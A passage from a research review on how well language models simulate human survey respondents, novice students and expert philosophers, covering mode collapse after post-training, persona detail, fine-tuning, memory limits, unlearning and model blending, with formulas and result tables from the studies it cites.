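Like always choosing the most common answer, sharpening can enlarge one expert–lay gap and shrink another. With an exponent of 3, groups at 60% and 40% move to 77% and 23%, so the gap grows from 20 points to 54, a gap recovery of 2.7. Groups at 90% and 80% move to 99.9% and 98.5%, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 1.4, a gap recovery of 0.14. This may partly explain why some simulated group differences are several times too large while others nearly vanish.

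The penalty limits the sharpening but does not prevent it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* shows that every reply the starting model could give keeps some probability. But *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing expected reward creates the pressure to collapse, and that the penalty only opposes that pressure. More preference labels would not help, because the formula describes the optimum that training approaches even with unlimited data.

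### Which explanations have experiments tested?

Although the derivation shows what could happen to replies in general, it does not show that the same process narrows survey answers given under a persona prompt. Li and colleagues did not test either hypothesis as a cause, because they changed neither the training text nor the training objective of any model.

Comparing a base model with its post-trained version comes closer to a causal test, because the two share the same earlier training. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) compared such pairs from several open model families on five collections of conversations, with each model writing a person's next turn. The base models assigned real human turns about the same probability as their own output. The post-trained models assigned their own output a very high probability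 and human turns a much lower one. Only the post-trained models were instructed to simulate the user, which may explain part of the difference.

The evidence conflicts on which stage of post-training reduces diversity. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites tests in which *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model on example replies, preserved diversity, while *direct preference optimization*, which trains it on preference labels, reduced it. After post-training, repeated answers to the same question all had the same meaning for 40% to 79% of the questions in a test of truthfulness. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites another comparison, in which some model families lost the most diversity in the supervised stage and others in the preference stage. It also cites a study in which reinforcement learning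 from human feedback reduced diversity in summaries but made no meaningful difference in instruction following.

There is fairly good evidence that post-training as a whole often narrows what a model writes, but weaker evidence that typicality bias is the reason. Zhang and colleagues confirmed the bias in preference datasets and argue that it plays a central role. The most direct test would be to train the same model on preference labels with and without the bias.

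For each question, Suchecki and Florès removed from the persona the three attributes that most influenced GPT-5-mini's answers. About half of the variance explained by the persona disappeared, and the remaining attributes compensated for only 14% to 19% of what the removed ones had contributed. The removed attributes therefore do drive the answers. The experiment does not show why the model weights them so heavily, and the researchers caution that they have not shown that post-training is the cause.

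### Why richer personas often fail

The obvious remedy is to use more detailed personas. According to the variance formula, these should explain more of the variance among real people, so even a model that returns typical answers should regain some of the lost spread.

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, measured how much personal detail improves a model's predictions of people's answers. They subtracted the average human answer to each question, then calculated how much of the remaining variation between people the predictions explained. GPT-4.1 explained 0.10% with an empty persona, 2.19% with demographic facts and 4.44% with each person's full record from earlier surveys. None of the other models or prompts they compared on this dataset did better.

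Human inconsistency accounts for only part of this failure. In another dataset, 2,057 people answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, and 61.2% of the variance in these differences was stable. Ahn and colleagues divided the stable part in two. Only 6.4 percentage points came from a general tendency to give higher or lower answers than other people. The other 54.8 points were specific to a person and a question, as when someone trusts doctors more than most people do but trusts banks less. The language model recovered about a third of the general part and a tenth of the specific part.

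A persona can help with specific answers only if it contains information relevant to the question. On ten questions about support for policies, the model recovered specific differences accounting for 13.4 percentage points of the variance, compared with 0.4 points on 29 questions outside the policy task. Similarly, "a cardiologist with twenty years' experience" does not indicate which of two defensible treatments that cardiologist prefers.

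Missing information may not be the whole problem, though. A conventional regression using the same survey records explained 9.00% of the differences, while GPT-4.1 explained 4.44%. The regression had the advantage of learning from other participants' answers to the same questions, but its result still shows that the records contained useful information that GPT-4.1 did not use.

Some kinds of detail may make personas more alike. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) gave models personas with only an age and gender, then added education, decision style and background. They recorded each model's internal activations as it answered questions about tastes and attitudes, and averaged these into one point per persona. In a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, the average distance between personas fell from 14.38 for the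 least detailed personas to 5.90 for the most detailed. They call this *persona manifold collapse*. Prompt length and wording did not fully explain it.

Distance between activations measures differences in opinion only indirectly, since long descriptions may resemble one another in ways that do not affect the answers. However, Bhattacharyya and colleagues also found that predictions in marketing tasks were less accurate with customer profiles than with age and gender alone. Average accuracy was 61.80% with age and gender, 52.66% with detailed profiles written by a model, and 50.74% with profiles defined by experts.

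These results seem to conflict with Ahn and colleagues' finding that more detail helps. A likely reason is that their detail came from earlier answers by the person being simulated, while the marketing profiles described a type of customer. More facts about a person can improve a prediction, but a longer description of a type mostly makes the model's answers more stereotyped.

Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, tested several kinds of persona detail separately on seven models and 100 open-ended questions. Naming an occupation in one sentence produced most of the gain in the variety of opinions. Adding a name, age, race, gender and location did not consistently help, and it reduced variety on three models. A life story of about 150 words helped a little. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, had a negligible effect, as did instructions to consider diverse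 perspectives. Yao measured how much the opinions differed from one another but did not compare them with real people's, so naming occupations may have increased variety without making the simulations more faithful.

### Training models to play personas

*The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models trained specifically for role-play produce more distinct simulated people. It used 1,144 invented personas, each with 26 attributes. The personas took a personality test of 44 statements, and the researchers compared the results with those of 2,058 real Americans. Their main measure, *coverage*, is the share of real people whose answers are close to those of at least one simulated person.

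Role-play training lowered coverage in both model families tested. A Llama model's coverage fell from 0.47 to 0.16 after fine-tuning on literary characters, and the fine-tuned model gave the middle answer 84% of the time. A Qwen model's coverage was 0.64, compared with 0.56 for a version fine-tuned for role-play and 0.38 for a related version that also had reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning made the answers more complex but moved them further from the range of real people.

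Every model that reliably reproduced the assigned personality traits also exaggerated them. In the original Qwen model, personas assigned a high level of a trait differed from those assigned a low level by 13.7 standard deviations; psychologists consider a difference of 2 huge. An unmistakable extravert makes a good role-play character, but real extraverts are usually less extreme.

Xiao and colleagues did not establish why the training failed. One plausible reason is that role-play training aims at consistent, recognizable characters and includes no target for how a whole population should vary. The results also depended on the task. The Llama model that collapsed most on the personality test used the widest range of answers on moral questions. All the models had already been through post-training, so the study cannot show how much post-training contributed to the original collapse. The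 researchers call it a "plausible, though unproven" contributor.

### Remedies and their measured gains

More promising remedies change the persona, the training, the choice of model or the form of the answer. Park, Zou and colleagues, in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and put the transcripts in the prompt, which gives the model more information about each person. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned models on real survey answers, so that training rewards matching the spread of human answers. Kang (2026), in *User Simulation via Language Models*, gave life stories to base models, which have not been post-trained. Zhang and colleagues kept the post-trained model but asked it for a probability distribution instead of one answer.

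| Remedy | Measured result |
|---|---|
| Interviews in the prompt (Park and colleagues) | 83% of people's own consistency, against 82% with survey answers and 86% with both |
| Fine-tuning on survey answers (Skobelev and colleagues) | Two simulated people agreed 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as two real ones before, and within 10% of the human rate after |
| Base models with life stories (Kang) | Closer to the distributions in Pew opinion polls than existing persona methods |
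| Base model writes, post-trained model selects (Kang and colleagues) | Best overall accuracy and diversity in tests on conversations |

These studies used different measures, so the table does not rank the remedies.

The interview result is less impressive than it looks. Simulations based on two-hour interviews scored only one percentage point higher than those based on survey answers. In a similar dataset, Ahn and colleagues found that predicting the average answer for everyone reached 92.6% of people's own consistency, while the language model reached 89.0%. So a high score can come almost entirely from knowing how people answer on average. The interviews may still have captured individual differences, but showing this would require comparing their score with the score from predicting the average answer.

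Fine-tuning on human answers has the clearest effect on spread. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on three large opinion surveys and measured how often two randomly drawn answers were the same. This rate is the sum of the squared shares, so a 60/40 split gives 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Sharpening the split to 77/23 raises the rate to 0.65, which is 1.24 times as high. Three of the models were too uniform before fine-tuning. With more than about 3,000 examples, the median for every model and survey was within 10% of the human rate. On one survey, however, very small training sets made the model that had started closest to the human rate more than twice as uniform as real people.

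This also suggests why role-play training failed where survey training succeeded. Supervised fine-tuning moves a model towards the distribution its examples come from, and literary characters are a poor sample of the public. By the same reasoning, survey answers from the public would be a poor sample of cardiologists' answers. Each example is one person's answer to one question, so 100 experts answering 30 questions each could supply 3,000 examples. The study's surveys covered the general public, so it did not test whether 3,000 examples would be enough for experts.

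Simulated answers can vary about as much as human answers and still fail to match the individuals they are meant to simulate. Ahn and colleagues examined a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on participants' earlier answers. The standard deviation of its predictions rose from 63% to 93% of the human level, but the specific differences it recovered between people fell from 4.31 to 1.71 percentage points of the variance. The typical error in its average answers also rose, from 8.6 to 20.3 points on a 100-point scale.

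The benefits of fine-tuning may also fail to carry over to new topics. In a collection of 210 social science experiments, a model fine-tuned on 170 of them explained 7.57% of individual differences in those studies but only 0.73% in the other 40. A model without this fine-tuning explained 1.77% in the same 40. Developers should therefore test a fine-tuned simulator on questions outside its training data.

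Base models offer a way to restore the variation within a persona without new human data. Kang and colleagues describe a base model as a mixture of all the people who wrote its training text:

p(u|c) = ∫ p(u|c,z) p(z|c) dz

Here u is the next thing someone writes, c is the text so far, and z is the unknown writer. The model in effect samples a writer who fits the text, then samples what that writer would say. Many people fit the description "a retired nurse in Ohio", so repeated runs should produce different nurses. This variation also makes it hard to keep one person consistent between questions. Kang's dissertation addresses this by having the base model write life stories in response to prompts such as "Tell me about yourself". The dissertation then matches the stories to the target population's demographics and uses each one as the context for a respondent's answers.

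Base models sometimes wander off topic or lose track of the person's goals in a long conversation. *Tandem models* are meant to prevent this by having a base model write several candidate replies and a post-trained model pick one without rewriting it. The selection step could favour typical replies, so developers should check how diverse the selected replies are. Base models may also not have an advantage on every task, since post-trained models did better overall at predicting survey distributions in SimBench.

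Asking a model for a distribution of answers, which Zhang and colleagues call *verbalized sampling*, is the easiest remedy to apply because it needs only a different prompt. It also fits the finding that models describe a group's answers better than they simulate its members. But in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), it worked no better than asking for all the answers. On a set of simple questions with up to 100 answers allowed, GPT-4o covered 77.6% of the possible answers with the original verbalized sampling prompt and 92.8% with the simpler request. That test measured how many different answers a model could list, which is easier than estimating how many people would give each one. Even an accurate set of percentages describes only one question at a time, so it cannot show which views the same people tend to hold.

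## Can a model simulate someone who knows less than it does?

Many simulated respondents are inaccurate because the persona contains too little about the person. Simulating a novice poses a different problem because the model has knowledge the novice lacks, and a persona prompt does not remove it.

A persona prompt gives the model more text to process but does not change its parameters, the numbers that store what it learned in training. A model told to be a fifth-grader can therefore work out the right answer about as easily as before. To answer like a child, it has to predict which questions a child would miss and which wrong answers the child would give, then write those answers. Post-training makes this harder because it rewards correct and helpful replies. Using a base or tandem model does not solve the problem, since a base model has already learned most of the same facts.

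*Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) calls the problem of simulating someone who knows less than the model the *competence paradox*. It argues that a model cannot "unknow" a method it has learned, and sets out what a faithful simulated learner would have to do instead. For example, a simulated child who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column should answer 63 to 82 − 25 (the right answer is 57) and make the same mistake on 71 − 38, even late in a long conversation. The child should still get 58 − 24 right, because the mistake makes no difference there. Answering 41 to the first problem would also be wrong, but that error would not show a teacher what the child misunderstands.

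### Why a lower score is not enough

Random errors can give a simulated class the right average score, as Balog and Bakken showed by turning some of the models' correct answers into wrong ones. A little arithmetic explains why the result was still a poor simulation. Llama 3.3 answered 96.6% of the reading questions correctly and the pupils 68.7%, so each correct answer has to become wrong with probability

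(0.966 − 0.687) / 0.966 ≈ 0.29

If the model originally answered question q correctly with probability d(q), it now does so with probability 0.71 × d(q). Because every probability falls by the same factor, the questions that were hardest for the model stay the hardest, whether or not children struggle with them. The random changes also add noise.

A developer who checked only the average and distribution of scores would probably still accept the simulated class as realistic. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between its score distribution and the pupils' fell from 0.679 to 0.102, but the rank correlation between its hard questions and the pupils' was only 0.065.

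### The Norwegian reading test

Balog and Bakken's reading test has 750 questions about 156 texts. For each of the 1,198 pupils in the evaluation half, the researchers had six models answer the same questions as the pupil, first with the fifth-grader prompt alone and then with two versions of a simulator that limits what a model can remember. The table gives the range across the six models.

| | Error in mean accuracy (points) | Divergence from pupils' scores | Correlation with pupils' question difficulty |
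|---|---|---|---|
| Other half of the pupils | 2.6 | 0.006 | 0.895 |
| Random guessing | 30.9 | 0.518 | 0.409 |
| Persona prompt | 26.9–29.8 | 0.634–0.773 | 0.241–0.326 |
| Memory of four facts from one reading | 3.1–12.9 | 0.086–0.188 | 0.224–0.377 |
| Memory of two facts chosen for each question | 22.6–28.1 | 0.418–0.668 | 0.285–0.455 |

When the researchers repeated the test on two of the models with a fully Norwegian prompt, accuracy fell by only 0.3 points, so the language of the persona prompt did not cause its near-perfect scores.

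Random guessing did better than the prompted models even at identifying hard questions, probably because of the question formats. A guesser gets half of the true-or-false questions right but seldom ticks exactly the right boxes when several answers are correct, and pupils also found questions with several correct answers the hardest. A correlation of about 0.41 is therefore a useful minimum standard for a simulator, because below that it predicts children's difficulties less well than the question formats alone.

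### A simulated reader with a limited memory

Balog and Bakken's simulator removes information instead of asking the model to ignore it. It is based on psychological research on working memory, which readers use to hold earlier parts of a text while they process new ones. Adults can hold about four items in working memory, and children aged ten or eleven can hold no more than that.

In the *single-pass* version, the model reads the text without seeing a particular question and writes down at most four facts. The program then removes the text, and in a separate step the model answers each question as a fifth-grader, using only those facts. One text is about unusual New Year's traditions, and one of its questions is what colour of underwear people in Brazil should wear to wish for love. If the model didn't write down the colour, it has to guess from three options.

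The *targeted* version imitates a child who looks at the question first and then scans the text for the answer. The model receives the question and the text, writes down at most two relevant facts, and then answers without access to the text. Two is the fewest facts that still let it combine information from different parts of the text.

The single-pass version made the scores much more realistic. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the error in mean accuracy fell from 28.5 points to 3.1, and the divergence fell from 0.713 to 0.086. The targeted version remained far too accurate, as expected of a reader who always finds the right sentence, but it was better at identifying hard questions. It did best on the 82 questions that require readers to connect or evaluate information, where the correlation rose from 0.279 to 0.556 for Llama 3.3 and from 0.405 to 0.594 for Flash-Lite.

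Across all questions, though, the targeted version's best correlation was 0.455, only slightly above random guessing and about half of what the other pupils achieved. The goals of producing realistic scores and matching question difficulty also conflict. When the researchers let single-pass readers remember more facts, scores became less realistic, while the match with question difficulty stayed the same or improved.

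Further tests suggest that the simulator works mostly by making the model less accurate, not by reproducing how children read. In one test, the model wrote down twelve facts and the program kept four at random. This worked about as well as letting the model pick the best four, so the amount of information kept matters more than which facts are kept. Random errors had also produced a divergence of 0.093 for Flash-Lite, almost as low as the 0.086 produced by the memory limit.

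The memory limit has an advantage over random errors because it doesn't require knowing the pupils' average score in advance. Balog and Bakken instead took the limits of four and two from the psychological literature. They acknowledge that the model picks out facts expertly and paraphrases them correctly, while a real child may remember a trivial detail or get the point wrong. The model can also still use its general knowledge to eliminate unlikely options when it answers.

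### Telling a model how able to be

For some purposes, a developer only needs a simulated weak student to do worse than a simulated strong one. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, tested this with more than 20 models on US medical licensing questions, the SAT college admission test and Cambridge English reading exams. They told the models to answer as a weak, average or strong student, and accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point. On the medical questions, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 94.6% with no persona to 93.9% as a weak student, while GPT-4o's rose from 95.2% to 96.0%.

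Many questions that are hard for people are also easy for the models. Of the third of medical questions that human examinees found hardest, 70.4% were answered correctly by more than nine in ten models. For SAT mathematics, the figure was 32.2%. A model that answers a question easily has no mistakes of its own to learn from about where people struggle.

Exam designers also want to know a question's *discrimination*, meaning how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones. The standard measure is a correlation across candidates:

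D(q) = corr(v(q), s)

where v(q) is 1 if a candidate answers question q correctly and 0 otherwise, and s is the candidate's total score. If weak candidates do as well on the question as strong ones, D is near 0. Predicting D is a stricter test than predicting difficulty, because it requires knowing how people of different ability differ.

*LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 42 models on 793 Cambridge reading questions, both with no persona and as low-, medium- and high-proficiency candidates. Scores rose with simulated proficiency in only 8 models. About 7 would show this pattern by chance, since three scores can fall in six orders. On average, the simulated high-proficiency candidates scored 0.56 points more than the low-proficiency ones. If the real groups differed by 30 points, the gap recovery would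 be 0.56/30, or about 0.02.

The researchers then treated each combination of model and prompt as one candidate and calculated each question's discrimination from the candidates' answers. Among questions for the same level of English, the rank correlation between these values and the human ones was 0.231. Nearly all of this correlation came from differences between models. The 42 models without personas reached 0.210, while the four prompts given to a single model averaged −0.006. Using a mixture of stronger and weaker models therefore helps a little in predicting how well a question separates stronger from weaker people, but changing the proficiency prompt adds almost nothing.

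The models' wrong answers show the same weakness. Their choices of wrong options correlated at 0.315 with how popular those options were among people, but at only 0.086 with how much more those options attracted weak candidates than strong ones.

Both studies deliberately used short prompts that did not describe any mistakes, so a detailed profile might work better. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026) cites a study in which prompts naming a school grade changed models' accuracy, although in some models the higher grades did not do better than the lower ones. In the paper's own tests on two medical exams, asking models which of two questions was harder was the most consistent guide to difficulty. Adding the models' answers as simulated examinees brought only small gains, within sampling error. A developer who wants to know what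 novices find hard may therefore do better to ask the model directly than to have it play a novice.

### Competence leakage in conversation

A simulated pupil needs to give only one answer to a test question, but in a conversation it has to keep up its misconceptions while a teacher probes them. Xu and colleagues studied this at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), a US testing organisation that has simulated pupils for teachers to practise with. Each pupil has a written profile of what the child knows and misunderstands and how the child reasons. Raphael, a third-grader, subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column and has calculated 325 − 74 as 351. When a teacher asked how many apples would be left if someone took 30 from 325, the simulated Raphael gave the correct answer, 295, although his own method gives 315.

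In the study's 130 transcripts, 488 of the simulated pupils' 3,339 utterances violated the profile. This rate of about one in seven does not show how often leakage happens, because the researchers selected transcripts in which people had already found at least one violation. In the subtraction scenario, 66.9% of violations showed knowledge or methods beyond the profile, and 12.4% showed self-awareness that the pupil should lack, such as recognising the mistake. The figures were 55.4% and 10.7% in a fifth-grade science scenario. In first-grade addition they were 36.5% and 7.7%, so more than half of the violations there were not leakage. Some of these were failures to show a skill that the pupil was supposed to have.

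Xu and colleagues then replayed cases of leakage to see whether it would recur. GPT-5.3-chat, the model behind the original conversations, violated Raphael's profile again in 61.7% of cases when it received the teacher's question alone. The rate was about 90% when it also received the original conversation, and 70.0% when it generated its own side of the conversation from the start. In the science scenario, the rates were 21.6% with the question alone and 33.3% to 47.1% with a conversation. Other models mostly showed the same pattern.

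Testing a simulated novice on isolated questions can therefore miss leakage, but how much it misses is uncertain because all of the replayed cases came from conversations in which the model had leaked. Restoring the conversation also restores whatever triggered the leak, so the leak should recur more often than with the question alone. A fairer comparison would also include cases that first leaked on a single question.

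Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, tested what makes simulated pupils abandon a mistake. Each model played a pupil who had given a wrong answer, then received one of three kinds of feedback. Targeted feedback addressed the misconception behind the answer, misaligned feedback addressed a different misconception, and generic feedback said only that the answer was wrong. The *selective flip score* is

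SFS = F_T − ½(F_M + F_G)

where F_T, F_M and F_G are the shares of pupils who switch to the correct answer after targeted, misaligned and generic feedback. A pupil who always needs the right explanation scores 1, and one who gives in to any correction scores 0.

Seven models scored close to 0. On arithmetic problems, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.10, switching to the correct answer 91% of the time after targeted feedback, 89% after misaligned feedback and 73% after generic feedback. Qwen3-4B switched at least 92% of the time after all three and scored 0.01. The models seem to respond to any correction by solving the problem properly. A tutoring system tested on these simulated pupils would appear to succeed even if it explained the wrong thing. However, real pupils might not score 1 either, since some children also reconsider when a teacher only says "try again".

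Leakage can show in how a simulated novice talks as well as in its answers. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) found that models asked to reason step by step as novices were too coherent, wordy and confident. Adding context to the prompts made the models even more coherent and wordy, because they resolved ambiguities that real novices leave open.

### Do stronger models make worse novices?

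Balog and Bakken found that stronger models were less realistic pupils. With the persona prompt, divergence rose from 0.646 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.732 for GPT-5.4, and from 0.713 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite to 0.773 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Xu and colleagues, however, found that more capable models generally kept to their profiles better. The difference between the prompts may explain the conflict. "Typical 10-11 year old" doesn't specify which mistakes to make, so a model that understands the text better gives better answers. Raphael's profile contains a rule for producing the mistake, and stronger models are usually better at following rules.

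Other results fit this explanation. When Do and colleagues told the models what the wrong answer was but not the misconception behind it, the Llama model with 70 billion parameters corrected itself more often than the one with 8 billion, which switched 73%, 68% and 59% of the time after the three kinds of feedback. Balog and Bakken also tried a more explicit prompt, which described a below-average reader who gets 65–70% of questions right. Llama 3.3 did not follow it and stayed about 28 points too accurate. Flash-Lite followed it, with an error of 7.3 points, and identified hard questions slightly better by rank correlation than it did with either memory limit (0.320 against 0.295 and 0.298).

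How well a model simulates someone who knows less also depends on the task. A model can reproduce Raphael's mistake by following a procedure step by step, but there is no such procedure for misunderstanding a story as a ten-year-old would. On the story task, the more capable models did worse even when they had only four facts to work with. GPT-5.4's average was off by 12.9 points, compared with 9.6 for GPT-4o-mini, and Gemini 3.7 Flash was off by 9.1 points, compared with 3.1 for Flash-Lite.

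The explanation is plausible but unproven, because neither study varied both model strength and how explicit the persona was. The ETS comparison is also biased against GPT-5.3-chat, because it replayed only cases where that model had failed. Other models might do better on those cases even if they leaked just as often overall. Higher reasoning effort did not reliably help GPT-5.5, which leaked slightly less on single questions but more in conversations. The two studies also measured different things, since a model can follow Raphael's profile perfectly without behaving like any real third-grader. A direct test would give weak and strong models the same reading questions, once with a vague persona and once with an explicit list of mistakes that real pupils made.

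### Limiting, removing or diluting knowledge

Written profiles and memory limits leave the model's knowledge in place and restrict what it uses. A memory limit is harder to get around because a model cannot reveal a detail it no longer has. But this works only when the knowledge comes from a text the program can withhold, so it will not stop a model from subtracting correctly.

*Machine unlearning* instead changes a model's parameters to remove particular knowledge. In *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models*, Song, Guo and Lin (2026) applied it to Mistral-7B, a small open model, using 2,074 multiple-choice questions about Python programming. They trained the model towards plausible wrong answers on the topics it was meant to forget, while preserving its performance on other questions. The original model answered about 85% of the test questions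 correctly. Accuracy fell to about 75% when the training covered a tenth of the questions on those topics, and below 50% when it covered two fifths or more. The model later regained some of the knowledge when another model coached it, which is useful for simulating a pupil who learns.

This shows that unlearning can reduce a model's knowledge by degrees. Song and colleagues did not compare the unlearned model's mistakes with those of real students, so their results do not show that it resembles a beginner. They also did not test it against a model prompted to act as a novice, although they say in their abstract that it did better than one.

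Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *PS²*, dilute a stronger model with a weaker one. They train the weaker model on wrong solutions written by GPT-4o, some based on misunderstood concepts and others on badly executed steps. At each word, both models give every candidate word a score, called a logit, and the simulator combines them:

z(p) = (1 − p) × z_weak + p × z_strong

The setting p runs from 0 for the weak model to 1 for the strong one. Suppose a question has two options, and the strong model gives the correct one a probability of 95% while the weak model gives it 20%. At p = 0.5, the simulated student chooses the correct option about 69% of the time. Developers can try many values of p and keep the one that brings the simulated student's test score closest to that of the students they want to simulate.

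As p rises, the simulated student's answers do move steadily towards the strong model's. If Δz is the difference between the two models' logits, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the strong model changes at the rate

dKL/dp = −(1 − p) × Var(Δz)

which is never positive. (Liu and colleagues' proof has the sign the wrong way round, but their conclusion holds.) The formula does not guarantee that accuracy rises with p. In their tests it did, and the simulated students stayed in the right order with three, five and seven levels of ability. Prompted students did not. When Liu and colleagues varied how much subject knowledge the prompt contained, the supposedly weakest students sometimes scored highest.

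The methods have different goals, so their results do not rank them:

| Method | Main result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Memory limit (Balog and Bakken) | Error in average score of 3–13 points, down from 27–30 | 1,198 pupils |
| Unlearning (Song and colleagues) | Accuracy below 50%, down from about 85% | The original model |
| Blend with an error-trained model (Liu and colleagues) | Correlation of 0.44–0.45 with real question difficulty; 0.36–0.38 for the best prompt | Answers from 5,533 students |
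| Training to keep misconceptions (Do and colleagues) | Selective flip score up by as much as 0.56 | The same models before training |

Of the methods that change what a model can do, the blend has the best evidence, because Liu and colleagues tested it against prompting, random noise and real students' answers. On short science answers, the blend produced text much closer to the students' than random noise did (a distance of 32.9 against 44.2). The benefit of training the weaker model on errors was less clear, since omitting it raised the distance to 36.9 but slightly improved another measure of similarity. All the models tested were small Llama models, and blending and unlearning require access to a model's internals, which developers of the strongest models seldom give.

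Do and colleagues train a model on ideal responses written by GPT-4o-mini, so it learns how a pupil with a misconception should behave in theory. *StudentSim* (2026) trains each simulator on one real learner's records and tests it on other records from the same person. Yuan and colleagues put this kind of calibration at the top of a five-level scale of simulated learners, whose lowest level is systems that do not specify the learner's knowledge.

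School subjects are a favourable case for all these methods, because teachers have catalogued what children know at each age and which mistakes they make. Nobody has a comparable list for an adult reading about a new diagnosis, so a developer would have to collect answers from real patients before writing an accurate profile or deciding what a model should unlearn.

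## Can a model simulate experts and their disagreements?

Simulations of novices fail mostly because the model's answers show knowledge that novices lack. Experts should be easier to simulate in this respect, since the answers don't have to leave out what the model learned from a field's textbooks and journals. But a faithful simulation also has to reproduce what experts disagree about, how much they disagree, and which views the same experts tend to hold. Philosophy is a good subject for testing this because its experts remain divided on many central questions and have published their answers.

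### Silicon philosophers

The PhilPapers Survey asks professional philosophers about 100 questions, such as whether God exists and whether the mind is physical. They can accept a view, lean towards it, stay agnostic, lean against it or reject it. Shi and Haupt collected 5,281 answers from the public profiles of 277 philosophers and had seven models answer as each of them. The profiles in the prompts contained none of the philosophers' opinions. The models were three commercial ones (GPT-5.1, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5), three small open ones, including Llama 3.1 8B, and a version of Llama 3.1 8B that the researchers had fine-tuned.

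The simulated philosophers disagreed much less than the real ones, with variance ratios between 0.42 and 0.69. Claude's answers varied the most of any model's, but even they did not vary on ten questions.

The models were most accurate where philosophers agree. On whether other people have minds, the human variance was only 0.002 and the models' typical error was 0.114, on a scale from 0 to 1. On arguments for the existence of God, the human variance was 0.17 and the typical error was 0.452. Predicting the average human answer for everyone would have given typical errors of about √0.002 = 0.04 and √0.17 = 0.41, so the models did worse than this baseline on both questions.

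The simulated opinions were also too strongly correlated across questions. Shi and Haupt found that the six dimensions that best explain who agrees with whom account for 22.4% of the variance among real philosophers and 28.0% to 33.5% in the simulations. The strongest dimension among real philosophers combined questions from logic, metaphysics and the philosophy of mind, while the strongest in GPT-4o's and Claude's answers consisted mostly of questions on one or two topics, such as consciousness. These models seem to link questions that sound alike.

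### The specialist effect

A philosopher's specialism sometimes predicts their views well. In the full 2020 PhilPapers survey, which had 1,785 respondents, 77.8% of specialists in the philosophy of religion believed in God, 60.8 percentage points more than other philosophers. The models wrongly treated some other specialisms as equally predictive. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more common each view was among specialists than among other philosophers.

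| Specialism and view | Full survey | The 277 philosophers | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancient philosophy, Aristotelian view of practical reason | +26 | +1.9 | +68.9 |
| Philosophy of biology, biological view of personal identity | Not significant | +11.4 | +43 |
| Philosophy of biology, psychological view of personal identity | – | +4.1 | −65.7 |

On the biological view, someone remains the same person as long as the same living organism survives, while on the psychological view, they do so as long as their memories and character are continuous. Studying evolution does not commit a philosopher to either view, yet GPT-5.1's correlation between specialising in the philosophy of biology and holding the biological view was 0.93. Among the 277 real philosophers, the highest correlation between any profile detail and any view was 0.57. The shared word "biology" probably explains much of the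 model's higher correlation. Similarly, all three commercial models strongly associated specialists in logic with logicism, the view that mathematics reduces to logic.

Even the link between specialising in philosophy of religion and believing in God was too strong in GPT-5.1's simulation. The correlation was 0.88, which Shi and Haupt count as a match for the human pattern. But if one philosopher in ten specialised in religion, the human percentages would give a correlation of only about 0.43, because most believers would work in other fields.

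The models therefore made philosophers as a whole too alike and some specialists too different from their colleagues. Simulated members of the public show the same pattern. If a developer simulates a panel of ethicists to judge a chatbot's replies, adding more specialisms to the prompts could make the panel disagree more, but not in the ways real ethicists do.

### Fine-tuning on philosophers' answers

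Shi and Haupt tried to improve the Llama model with direct preference optimization, using 3,434 answers from 226 philosophers in an earlier PhilPapers survey. In each training pair, the preferred reply was the philosopher's real answer, and the rejected one was its opposite.

Training brought the strength of the correlations between questions closer to the human level. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the simulated and human distributions fell from 0.155 to 0.062. However, the match between individual simulated and human correlations rose only from 0.064 to 0.083, so the model was still poor at linking the right views. Training also made the spread of answers worse. Variance fell from 0.042 to 0.028, and on 15 questions every simulated philosopher gave the same answer.

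The training method itself could explain the loss of spread. The earlier survey's answers came without profiles, so nothing in the training data told the model which philosophers would accept a view and which would reject it. If a share p accepts the view, the training objective is at its optimum when

π(accept) / π(reject) = [π_ref(accept) / π_ref(reject)] × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

where π_ref is again the starting model and β the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. Shi and Haupt set β to 0.1, which makes the exponent 10. A model that began undecided and learned from a 60/40 split would end with odds of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. Their short training run would not have reached this optimum, and they did not test the explanation, but it predicts a loss of spread like the one they found.

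### How reliable are the results on philosophers?

The specialist effect is better established than the exact loss of variance. Shi and Haupt ran the models at temperature 0, which makes a model always choose its most probable next word. This removes any variation the model might have produced among philosophers with the same profile. It explains some of the lost variance, but probably only a small part, because repeated answers restored little of the missing variation in Suchecki and Florès's European data.

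Missing data are a bigger problem. The 277 philosophers left 80.9% of the possible answers blank, and the researchers believe they mostly skipped questions outside their expertise. The models answered between 36% and 70% of the time, often for philosophers who had skipped the question. If those philosophers had answered, many might have chosen "agnostic", which could have lowered the human variance.

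The missing answers weaken the comparison of correlations even more. If philosophers had skipped questions at random, an average pair of questions would share only about 10 respondents (0.191² × 277). Correlations based on ten people are very noisy, so even a perfect simulation would match them poorly. A better test would use only the questions that both the philosopher and the simulation answered, and split the human sample to measure how closely two groups of philosophers match.

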